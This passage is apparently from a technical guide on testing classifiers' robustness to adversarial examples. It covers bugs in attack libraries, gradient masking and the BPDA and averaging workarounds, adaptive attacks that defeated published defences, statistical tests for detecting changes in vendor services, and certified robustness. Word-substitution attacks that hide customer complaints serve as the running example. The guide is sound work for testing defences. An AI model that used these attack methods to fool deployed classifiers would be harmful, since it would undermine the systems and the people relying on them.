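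| What the limit restricts | Inventors' APGD | ART's APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 90.9% | 25.6% |
| Square root of the sum of squared changes (L2) | 92.9% | about 72% |
| Largest single change (Linf) | 97.5% | 77.5% |

Cinà and colleagues trace the gap under L1 to a default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the inventors' code starts from one, so ART used up its passes before it could try smaller limits. The extra starts might not hurt a team that tests one fixed limit with no cap on passes. The result is a good reason to check ART's settings, but it doesn't show that ART computes APGD wrongly.

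An attack's original code can be a worse choice than a reimplementation. On ImageNet, under the largest-change limit, the original code scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The two use different loss functions by default.

Torchattacks' version of APGD hardly ran in the main tests, averaging one prediction per image and no gradient computations. Its success rate against the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2% with no limit on the size of the change, which is probably just the share of images the model already got wrong. When the researchers attacked one image at a time, the same code ranked among the best, and they don't explain why. Counting predictions and gradient computations, as the `predict` function for ART counts queries, would reveal this fault at once.

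The paper also lists five programming errors:

- The original code for the Brendel & Bethge attack crashes if its starting images aren't misclassified.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if one image's label equals the number of classes.
- Torchattacks' FAB crashes under an L1 limit because the code has no case for it.
- ART's JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time, has no untargeted version.
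- Foolbox's FMN crashes when the limit restricts how many pixels can change.

The missing version of JSMA isn't a bug, and a team would notice the other errors because they stop the run. Silent faults are more dangerous. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found one in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image of the search, even when an earlier image had fooled the model and the last one didn't. If PGD fools the model at step 30 but the model classifies the final image correctly at step 40, the attack is counted as a failure. Later releases may have fixed this, so a team should test the version it uses.

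### Gradient masking

A correctly programmed attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but following the model's gradients doesn't lead to them.

Suppose the photo classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before it analyses the image. Values of 128 and 129 both become 128, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, so it leaves the photograph where it started, and the classifier looks as accurate under attack as on unaltered photographs. But raising the value by 5, to 133, makes it round to 136. An attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8 can still change the value the model receives by 8.

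In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three causes of masking and a way around each. The first is a component with no usable gradient, such as the rounding step. The attacker keeps the rounding when making a prediction but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged, a method called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The second is randomness, such as resizing each image at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The third is a defence that passes the image through a network many times, which can make gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid this by searching over a different set of variables.

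AttackBench includes a model whose design masks gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, so a small change to the image can make the model's scores jump. Under the largest-change limit, FAB's original code scored between 95% and 98% on the other four CIFAR-10 models but 0.8% on this one. FAB still fooled the model on 97.4% of images, but with changes far larger than necessary. APGD scored 93.2% on the same model. The model would have looked very robust to a team that ran only FAB with a small limit.

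Rounded scores can hinder a score-based search in a similar way. If the complaint service rounded its scores to one decimal place, it would return 0.9 for the original message and for the versions with "damaged" and "cracked". TextFooler could no longer detect that "cracked" had lowered the score, although the service would be just as easy to fool.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

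- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the change still doesn't fool the model on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is a strong reason to distrust a robustness score, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the score is right. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that the five signs miss some cases of masking, particularly in defences that add random noise inside the network.

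### Defences that fell to adapted attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with such attacks. All nine had been presented as robust against attackers with full access, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The adaptive attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The two defences without masking both used forms of adversarial training.

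Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The team then defeated all 13 of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences. They had chosen the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But it does show that a test described as adaptive could still be too weak, often because the defenders had reused an attack adapted to an older defence.

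Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 defences without new techniques, using simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. They conclude that adapting attacks to defences cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13. This limits what a toolkit can establish, since its recipes aren't tailored to the defence being tested.

A spelling corrector in front of the complaint service, for example, would change DeepWordBug's "brokn" back to "broken". An adapted attack would use typos that are themselves words, such as "broker", which the corrector might leave unchanged. Most readers would still understand "The replacement part arrived broker" as a complaint with a typo.

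A team that attacks the service through its normal interface at least tests the whole system, including any spelling corrector, while a team that attacks a downloaded model can easily leave out part of the system. Pintor and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the researchers removed the JPEG compression step from the model before attacking it. The altered images then had to fool the model after compression, which the search had not taken into account.

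Although teams now have better tools for finding faulty attacks, there is little evidence that such evaluations have become reliable since 2020. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues described them as often inconsistent, with mismatched models, unequal computing budgets and attack code that nobody had checked against the original. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but costly for large models and ineffective against types of attack not used in training. However, its latest example of the cycle is the 2020 study of 13 defences, so it offers little evidence about how well researchers have tested more recent ones.

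### Checking the attack

The most direct check is to attack a reference model, a fixed local model with a published attack result. In the example from TextAttack's introduction, DeepWordBug cut the number of film reviews a model classified correctly from 157 to 29 out of 200. The team can repeat that attack with the same model, reviews and settings. If the model still classifies 33 reviews correctly, a difference between software versions might explain the gap, but 120 would mean something is broken. The team should then attack the reference model with the settings from its own test, including the cap of 200 queries, to see how much they weaken the attack.

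The best reference model is moderately robust. Even a poor attack can bring an undefended image model close to 0% accuracy, so testing on one exposes only gross faults in the attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a limit of 0.031, about 8/255. If the team's attack leaves that model at 65%, the attack is too weak. This test checks only the attack. To check the connection to the real service, the team can confirm that the query log contains altered messages, then send a few by hand and compare the scores.

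Next, the team makes the attack easier and confirms that accuracy falls. It can use its 50 trial messages, of which the service might classify 46 correctly. A healthy attack could give results like these:

| Largest share of words changed | Queries per message | Messages held, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 200 | 27 |
| One in five | 600 | 24 |
| Two in five | 600 | 15 |
| No cap | 600 | 8 |

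These runs need at most 92,000 queries, so the team may have to use fewer messages or ask the vendor for a larger allowance. If every row had 27 in the last column, the new settings might not have taken effect, or the search might be getting no useful information from the scores. The altered messages don't need human review here, because the team is testing the search and won't publish the figures.

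If a team removes the limit on how much an attack can change an image, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attack could replace the photograph with one of a different part. TextFooler may not reduce accuracy to zero even without a cap on how many words it changes, because it can still use only near-synonyms.

An attacker with more access to a model should do at least as well as one with less. If the team has the photo classifier's weights, it can run PGD and Square Attack under the same limit and compare the results image by image. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where PGD fails, the gradients are probably misleading. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used score-based or label-only attacks for this reason, even though they had the weights.

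This comparison is fair only if both attacks have the same limit and enough queries. Guo and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with label-only attacks met neither condition. For the complaint service, the randomly altered copies are a better test. If many of them stay within the limit and cause errors on messages where TextFooler failed, TextFooler's search is missing easy adversarial examples.

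A refused request or a timeout can also look like resistance. To stop an attack that has used its 2,000 passes, AttackBench's wrapper deliberately returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack finishes without an error and finds nothing more. A vendor's service could have the same effect by accident. If it answered "complaint" by default when overloaded, every overload on a real complaint would count as resistance.

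The team's wrapper stops the run when the service doesn't answer. Suppose it had skipped the refused requests, and that this affected 30 of the 276 messages that withstood the attack. The attack might have succeeded on any or all of those 30, so accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 246/500 (49.2%) to 276/500 (55.2%). The team should attack those messages again and separately report any that still get no answer. It shouldn't count the vendor's rate limit as robustness in the classifier, because the limit doesn't stop a dealer who sends one carefully prepared message.

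Finally, the team can run the same attack from two libraries, using the same limit, number of steps, random starts, loss function and pixel scale. Differences in these settings explain several of AttackBench's largest gaps. If the totals still differ, the team can send each library's adversarial examples to the classifier again. Any example that causes an error within the limit is genuine, and a library that missed it was too weak on that input. For text, OpenAttack has its own version of TextFooler, but the team would need to compare the word lists and similarity checks first.

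### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned the common faults into six automatic indicators. They used them to re-evaluate seven published defences, and found signs that the robustness claims for six further models from a public benchmark might also be unreliable. The indicators were designed for attacks that use gradients, but some also work with less access:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy | With labels only |
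|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA | Doesn't apply |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws | Partly: check whether the label varies |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different input | Keep the best result | Yes, from the query log |
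| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought 1% or more of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones | Partly: check whether the change is still shrinking |
| Transfer failure | The altered input fools the surrogate but not the target | A surrogate that includes the whole defence | Yes |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | A different loss function | Yes |

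The test for incomplete optimisation uses the best loss found so far at each step. In this version of the attack, a lower loss is better for the attacker. If $\hat L_t$ is the best loss after step $t$ and the attack takes $n$ steps, the indicator is

$$D = \frac{|\hat L_n - \hat L_{n-10}|}{\hat L_{\max} - \hat L_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the best loss falls from 4.0 to 1.0 over 40 steps and is still 1.3 after step 30. Then $D = 0.3/3.0 = 10\%$, well above the 1% threshold, so the attack stopped too early.

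The order of the checks saves computing time. The team first looks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random sample, because either could make a full run pointless. The stability test uses 100 slightly altered copies of each input. After the full run, the team checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fixes what it finds and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no indicator explains why, the team runs it on a small sample with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues compare the method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

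### What remains with label-only access

A team that sees only labels can still attack a reference model, raise the perturbation limit and the query budget, try random alterations, compare two libraries and count refused requests. It can also search the query log for adversarial images that the attack found but did not return. HopSkipJump, for example, sends many images while it estimates a direction, and one of them may be both misclassified and within 8/255 of the original. The search needs no further queries because the log contains every image and its label.

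Without scores or weights, the team can't compare its result with a stronger attack on the same service, but it can make that comparison on a local model. It first attacks the model with full access, then hides everything except the label and runs the label-only attack under the same limit. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, a team that used only SignFlip, a label-only attack, against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would have missed about nine-tenths of the weaknesses that AutoAttack found. The gap may be larger or smaller on the vendor's service, but a gap this large is a good reason to ask the vendor for scores.

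## How does a team measure again and tell whether anything changed?

In January 2027 the complaint service's team repeats its October attack with the same 500 messages, recipe (TextFooler), limit and 200 queries per message. This time the service classifies 251 messages correctly after the attack, down from 276, so accuracy under attack has fallen from 55.2% to 50.2%. The vendor may have changed its model. But the score also depends on the attack software, the files it downloads, the test messages and chance, so the team could get a different score from an identical service.

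| What can change | Example | How the team can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's service | A new model, or scores with fewer decimal places | Send saved adversarial examples again, then attack again |
| TextAttack | A bug fix alters which substitutes it tries | Attack the reference model again |
| Helper models and word lists | TextFooler downloads different word vectors | Compare checksums of the download folder |
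| The test data | Someone corrects a label | Compare checksums of the frozen test set |
| Chance | A message that scored 0.49 yesterday scores 0.51 today | Run the attack twice on one day |

Correcting a label affects the attack results as well as clean accuracy. If the file wrongly listed a message as a complaint in October, TextFooler edited that message to move the classifier away from a wrong label. The team should drop the message from both runs rather than correct it in one.

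### Updates to the attack software

Updating a toolkit can change a score. According to TextAttack's release notes, QData fixed a bug in version 0.2.15 that put the least likely words first when a language model filled a gap in a sentence, a step used in both BAE and BERT-Attack. For "The replacement part arrived ___", this bug would favour a bizarre word over "damaged". Bizarre words might fool a classifier more often, or the sentence check might reject more of them, so the fix could have raised or lowered a score.

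The same release gave TextBugger, a recipe that makes typo-like changes, new default parameters and a new way of splitting text into words that handles look-alike characters. A team that ran the same command before and after the update therefore ran two different attacks. The release also corrected the low query counts, so a team comparing average queries from before and after could have wrongly concluded that a service had become harder to fool. The complaint team avoids this problem by keeping its own query log.

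Version 0.3.7 made the word-ranking search behind TextFooler use fewer queries when an attack rules out some words in advance, as TextFooler does with stop words. This only saves money if there is no query budget, but under a budget of 200, TextFooler can use the saved queries to try more substitutes. In October, 61 attacks stopped because they reached the budget, and an update like this could make some of them succeed even if the service hasn't changed. The same version also fixed a fault in PWWS and changed a genetic-search recipe to match its paper.

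Some recipes still differ from their papers. The BERT-Attack recipe, for example, uses 8 candidates per word instead of the paper's 48. If ranking the words of a 20-word message leaves about 180 of the 200 queries, the attack can fully test three words with 48 candidates each, or all 20 with 8 each. More candidates give each word a better chance of a damaging substitute but leave more words untried, so under a query budget they could raise or lower the success rate. TextAttack's PWWS recipe also leaves out the paper's special treatment of names. A gap between a published score and the team's own may therefore have nothing to do with the classifier.

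Helper models and libraries can change even when the attack recipe doesn't. According to the release notes, version 0.3.5 repaired the Universal Sentence Encoder after a problem with TensorFlow, and version 0.3.7 updated five supporting libraries. A slightly different similarity score from the encoder can add or remove candidates in TextFooler's search.

TextAttack's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a separate virtual environment, which stops other projects from changing these libraries. For library problems, it suggests first trying `pip install --force-reinstall textattack`. That command names no version, so it can install newer versions of TextAttack and its libraries, and running it between two measurements could change the attack. Rebuilding the environment from the package list in the run record is safer. The page also explains how to install the development copy, which normally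 has newer bug fixes but can change from day to day, so it is a poor basis for a comparison.

### Services that change without notice

Vendors change their classifiers. For *HAPI* (2022), Chen, Jin and colleagues sent the same test data to commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. On IMDB film reviews, Amazon's sentiment classifier changed about 11% of its predictions between measurements. Its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point because the new version corrected some errors and made new ones. Baidu's sentiment classifier changed none of its predictions.

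Confidence scores can change too. On recordings of spoken digits, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by 31.7% in a year while its accuracy fell slightly. Such a change can affect TextFooler's search even if the service still gives every unaltered message the same label.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 language model endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first piece of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year (about one every 14 months). The yearly rate ranged from zero for OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint for Fireworks.

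These are only suspected changes, because the researchers had no independent record of what the providers had done. They asked four of the providers about earlier cases. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the output. It looks for inputs on which two answers are almost tied. To find them, it sends many short inputs three times each, with random sampling set as low as possible, and keeps those that get more than one answer. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the input then gets only one answer. Over 23 days, the method detected eight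 lasting changes across 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Neither method measures robustness or identifies the cause of a change. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes from generated text, acknowledges that detection doesn't identify the cause but argues that it still helps developers decide where to start looking. Most of this evidence comes from general language models, so a vendor's dedicated complaint classifier may change less often. If the complaint team detects a change, it has a reason to attack the classifier again.

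A service can also answer the same message differently when nobody has changed the model. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model's output can therefore depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch, even with random sampling off. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can decide whether an attack succeeds if the altered message scores almost exactly 0.5. It can also change which word TextFooler picks early in a search, such as "cracked" instead of "busted", and so lead to a different final message.

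### Replay or a fresh attack?

A team can replay saved adversarial examples by sending them to the classifier again, or run a fresh attack that searches again for adversarial examples against the current classifier. Replaying October's 184 examples takes 184 queries, while a fresh attack can take 92,500.

Suppose that in the January replay, 110 of the 184 examples still cause errors and the service now labels the other 74 correctly. The fresh attack gave an accuracy under attack of 50.2%. Adding the 74 to October's 276 would overstate that accuracy as 350/500, or 70%.

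Replaying the 184 saved adversarial examples makes a changed model look more robust than it is, because the examples were fitted to the old one. TextFooler selected "busted" and "component" because those words lowered the old service's scores. The new service might label "The replacement component arrived busted" correctly and still get "The replacement piece arrived cracked" wrong. Replay is in effect a transfer attack, with the old service as the surrogate model. It also leaves out the 276 messages on which the October attack failed, since the team has no adversarial examples for them, so it can't show whether the new service is weaker on those messages.

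But replay is good at detecting change. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the altered message close to the boundary between the two labels. Such messages resemble the near-ties that Chauvin and colleagues look for, so even a small change to the model can move some of them back across the boundary.

The team can improve the replay by adding near misses from the query log, which are altered messages that the service still labelled correctly in October but with a score close to 0.5. A set of 100 texts might contain 40 adversarial examples, 40 near misses and 20 unaltered messages. The near misses can reveal new errors, and the unaltered messages show whether ordinary inputs are affected. The team should save the scores as well as the labels, since a shift in most of the scores is a strong sign of a change even if few labels flip.

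In January, an old example may still cause an error on a message where the fresh attack failed. The team should report that error but leave it out of the comparison with October, because including it would compare the results of two attacks on the January service with those of only one on the October service.

### Did the tool change, or the service?

On the day of each fresh attack, the team also attacks its reference model with the same recipe and settings. The model's weights are fixed, so a different result points to the attack software or its helper files:

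| Reference model | Service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | Same result | No detectable change |
| Same result | Different result | The service changed, or chance |
| Different result | Same result | The attack changed, and may be hiding a change in the service |
| Different result | Different result | The attack changed, and the service may have changed too |

The team should compare results text by text, because equal totals can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the reference model withstood the attack on 61 of 200 film reviews in October and withstands it on the same 61 in January. The attack probably still works as it did, so the fall from 276 to 251 likely has another cause.

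If the reference model withstood the attack on only 49 reviews in January, the team couldn't correct the service's score by adding six percentage points, because a change in the attack may affect one model much more than another. Instead, the team should rebuild the October environment and attack the service again. If it has to upgrade TextAttack, it can run the old and new versions against the service on the same day and start a new series of scores with the new version.

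The reference model runs locally, so it doesn't test the wrapper, which is the code that connects TextAttack to the vendor. If someone edits the wrapper, the service's result may change while the reference result stays the same. The same can happen if the vendor starts rounding the scores it returns to one decimal place. The team should compare the wrapper's checksum with the earlier one and look at a few raw answers before concluding that the vendor has a new model.

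To see how much results vary by chance, the team runs the fresh attack on the service twice on the same day with the same seed, so any differences should come from the service. Suppose 251 messages hold in the first run and 253 in the second, with 9 newly failing and 11 newly holding. The results then differ for 20 messages, although the team knows of no change to the service.

A same-day comparison can underestimate the noise, because unusual conditions on the vendor's servers may last all day. If the budget allows, another run a few days later is a useful check. For DeepWordBug, the team should also try a second seed to see how much the toolkit's own random choices affect the result.

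### Testing the fall from 276 to 251

The two totals don't show how many messages changed. Matching the October and January results message by message gives this table:

| | Held in January | Did not hold in January | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held in October** | 216 | 60 | 276 |
| **Did not hold in October** | 35 | 189 | 224 |
| **Total** | 251 | 249 | 500 |

Sixty messages newly fail and 35 newly hold, so 95 results changed, compared with 20 between the two runs on the same day. This suggests that chance alone doesn't explain most of the 95. But the total doesn't show that the service got worse, because equal numbers could change in each direction.

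McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks the direction. If the service were as robust as before, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, and the team would expect about 47 or 48 of each kind. With $b$ for the messages that newly fail and $c$ for those that newly hold, the test without a continuity correction gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-35)^2}{60+35} = \frac{625}{95} = 6.58.$$

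The p-value is about 0.01. If robustness hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 comparisons.

A team that treated the two runs as separate samples would reach a different conclusion. Across both runs, 527 of 1,000 results held, or 52.7%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 0.473}{500}} = 3.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

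The 5-point fall is only 1.58 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The team would probably dismiss it as chance.

The separate-sample calculation allows for the possibility that January's messages happened to be easier to attack than October's. That can't have happened here, because they are the same messages. A message that is easy to attack is usually easy both times, and its two results cancel out in the comparison. Only the messages whose results changed contribute to the uncertainty. Kübler and colleagues show that if accuracy hasn't really changed, the variance of the measured difference is the share of changed results divided by the number of test items. Here, the standard error is

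$$\sqrt{\frac{95/500}{500}} = 1.9 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the fall is 2.56 times that. Squaring 2.56 gives McNemar's 6.58, apart from rounding.

Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect whether compressing a language model to cut its running costs makes it less accurate. In their typical case, with accuracy near 50% and 10% of results changing, treating the runs as separate overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. For the complaint service, the factor is 1.6. By combining several benchmarks, their method detected an accuracy drop of only 0.79 percentage points in a compressed Llama 3.1 model (p = 0.000017).

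They recommend an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test, which calculates how often 95 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 60 heads. If `held_october` and `held_january` are Python sets of message numbers, the calculation takes a few lines:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

newly_fail = len(held_october - held_january)
newly_hold = len(held_january - held_october)
result = binomtest(newly_fail, newly_fail + newly_hold, 0.5,
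                   alternative="greater")
print(result.pvalue)    # about 0.007
```

A one-sided test suits a team that only wants to know whether the service got worse. A team that also wants to detect improvements should use `alternative="two-sided"`, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. The team has to choose before it sees the results.

The team should report the size of the fall along with the p-value. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points, so the real change could be trivial or serious. The test also assumes that messages change independently. If 30 of the 500 were copies of one template, they might all change together, and the p-value would then be too small.

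Neither the test nor the interval accounts for altered messages whose original label is no longer correct. If January's attack produced more of these, some of the drop isn't real. The reviewers should read altered messages from both runs in one shuffled list, without knowing which run each came from. The list should include more than the 95 messages whose results changed, because a message that failed both times might have an invalid alteration in October and a valid one in January, which would make it a new failure.

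### A schedule and a rule for alarms

A small replay is cheap enough to run every week, while a fresh attack each quarter measures how robust the service is now:

| When | What the team runs | Most queries to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Replay of 100 saved texts | 100 |
| Every quarter | Fresh attack on all 500 messages, and on the reference model | 92,500 |
| After an announced change or a replay alarm | The same fresh attack | 92,500 |
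| Once a year | A second fresh attack on the same day | 92,500 |

Running only the scheduled TextFooler attacks takes at most 467,700 queries a year. The vendor approved only 300,000 requests over 12 days in October, so the team needs permission for the continuing schedule.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the team treats any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, an unchanged service has about a 19% chance of causing at least one in four independent comparisons:

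$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%.$$

With a weekly test at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 93%. A simple remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of fresh attacks planned for the year. With four attacks, the threshold is 0.0125. If the team also expects two announced changes, it should plan for six attacks and use 0.0083.

The team should also choose one main figure, such as accuracy under TextFooler, to trigger the alarm. Testing three attacks and their combined result every quarter would mean 16 tests a year, each of which could raise a false alarm.

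Statistical significance alone is a poor reason to contact the vendor, because with enough messages even a trivial fall becomes significant. When monitoring language models, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The complaint team could similarly require both a p-value below 0.0125 and a fall of at least three percentage points.

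January's result meets both conditions under the uncorrected McNemar test (p = 0.0103) but narrowly misses the threshold under the exact two-sided version (p = 0.013). Because the result is so close, the team should repeat the attack within a few days. If the second run shows a similar fall and the reference model hasn't changed, the team has good reason to ask the vendor what happened.

If there is no alarm, that doesn't show that nothing changed. The chance of detecting a real fall of size $\delta$ is roughly

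$$\Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{\frac{N}{p}} - 2.50\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of messages, $p$ is the share of results that change and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2.50 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.0125. With 500 messages and 19% of results changing, the team would detect a real fall of five points only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the fall would have to be about 6.5 points, or 3.3 points with 2,000 messages.

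For extra runs between quarters, the team can save queries by attacking fewer messages. McNemar's test uses only the messages whose results changed between runs, so the rest of the 500 use queries without adding evidence of a change. Kübler and colleagues cut one large benchmark by almost half by removing questions that were unlikely to change, and kept most of the useful ones. The complaint team could choose messages whose October attacks ended near the decision boundary, but it has to include both attacks that narrowly failed and attacks that narrowly succeeded. If it chose only messages where the attack narrowly failed, ordinary noise would look like a decline in robustness. The team still needs the full set to report accuracy under attack.

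The weekly replay needs a separate rule. The team first sends its 100 texts several times over a few days to see how many labels normally differ from the saved ones. Suppose the average is three. If the texts vary independently and each has a 3% chance of differing, ten or more will differ in about one week in 1,100. If the team sets the alarm at ten, it therefore has about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

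That rule can miss a slow change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. If $d_t$ is the number of labels that differ in week $t$, one version calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - 5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 10. Suppose 6, 8, 7, 9 and 8 labels differ in five successive weeks. The running total goes from 0 to 1, 4, 6, 10 and 13, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single week reached ten. The values 5 and 10 are only examples. The team should try them on its own records, because low values cause false alarms and high ones delay real alarms.

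When the replay triggers an alarm, the team sends the 100 texts again the next day. If the labels still differ, the team runs a new attack. It still runs the quarterly attack when the replay triggers no alarm, because 100 texts can miss a change that affects other kinds of messages.

### Renewing the test set

After a year or two, the frozen messages may no longer resemble the company's traffic. Customers write about new products, and staff may have changed what they count as a complaint. If the vendor trains on the messages it receives, the service may improve on the test set without improving on anything else.

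If the team just switched to new messages, it couldn't tell whether a different result came from a change in the service or from a harder or easier test set. It should therefore attack both sets once, on the same day and with the same settings. Suppose that in October 2027 the service withstands the attack on 255 of the 500 old messages (51.0%) and 274 of the 500 new ones (54.8%). The 3.8-point gap can't be a change over time, because both results are from the same day. Since the two sets contain different messages, the separate-sample test applies. It gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the gap could easily be chance.

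The team should compare the next quarter's results on the new set, message by message, with those behind the 54.8% score, and show a break in the chart of scores where the new set begins. The overlapping run also gives a rough check on whether the vendor has trained on the old messages. If it had, the service would probably do better on the old set than on the new one, although the old messages might also be easier.

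The overlap requires up to 92,500 extra queries for each attack. The team can use fewer queries by replacing only 100 of the 500 messages each year. It can then run McNemar's test on the 400 messages that both versions share, and attack the whole set only once. However, some messages stay in the set for five years, so this works best when the company's products and its definition of a complaint change slowly.

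## How much does the score say about security?

The complaint service's team can now measure accuracy under attack and detect most large changes in it. Its managers will want to know whether the service is secure, but the reviewed October score of 69% isn't enough to determine that. The score is only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and it covers only the kinds of alteration the team tested.

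### An upper limit on robustness

The service's true robustness on the test set, $r$, is the share of messages that it would label correctly in every version the perturbation limit permits. An attack tries only some of those versions, so $r \le U$, where $U$ is the reviewed accuracy under attack, apart from the uncertainty of the review.

Calculating $r$ exactly is usually impractical. Djilani and colleagues point out that for image classifiers under the common pixel limits, the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

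A better attack can lower $U$ without any change in the model. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES, an attack that combines several surrogate models and uses queries to decide how much weight each one gets. Its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the surrogates included recent robust models, so the share of images that kept their label fell from about 99% to 87%. Another attack, LGV, is among the strongest transfer attacks. Its success rate was 87.39% on an undefended model but 2.17% against a defence from 2020, so a team that ran only LGV would have thought the defended model almost immune.

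The score measures robustness only to alterations within the limit. In October, TextFooler could replace at most one word in five with near-synonyms. A dealer who wants to bury a complaint could also add three cheerful sentences to it, translate it or attach it as a photograph of a letter. With these extra options, the dealer will succeed at least as often as someone who can only swap synonyms, so robustness against the dealer is at most $r$ and may be far lower.

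### Certified robustness and lower limits

A certified method proves that no alteration within a stated limit can change the label of a given input. If it proves this for a share $L$ of the test inputs, and the classifier labels them correctly, then

$$L \le r \le U.$$

An input without a proof may still be robust, so $L$ is only a lower limit. The team has no proofs for the complaint service, so $L$ is zero and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to about 69%.

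Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, describe the main kinds of certification. Set propagation follows all the permitted versions of an input through the network together and checks that none can reach another label. This requires the weights. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, where $p$ is more than half, then no alteration with an L2 size below

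$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.90$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

That looks generous beside a pixel limit of 8/255, or 0.03, but the two limits measure different things. An alteration that moves all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255 has an L2 size of

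$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2,$$

which is 38 times the certified radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the whole photograph, the certificate covers a shift of only a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A certificate needs its limit stated just as much as an attack result does.

Smoothing requires only labels, so a team could in principle wrap it around a vendor's image service. The proof would apply to the majority vote and not to the service's ordinary answers, so the team would have to send hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of each photograph in daily use. Classifiers also tend to do badly on very noisy pictures unless they were trained on them, and only the vendor can do that training. Chistyakova and Pautov list slow answers, changes to training, fewer possible model designs and lower accuracy among the reasons that commercial services rarely use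 certified methods.

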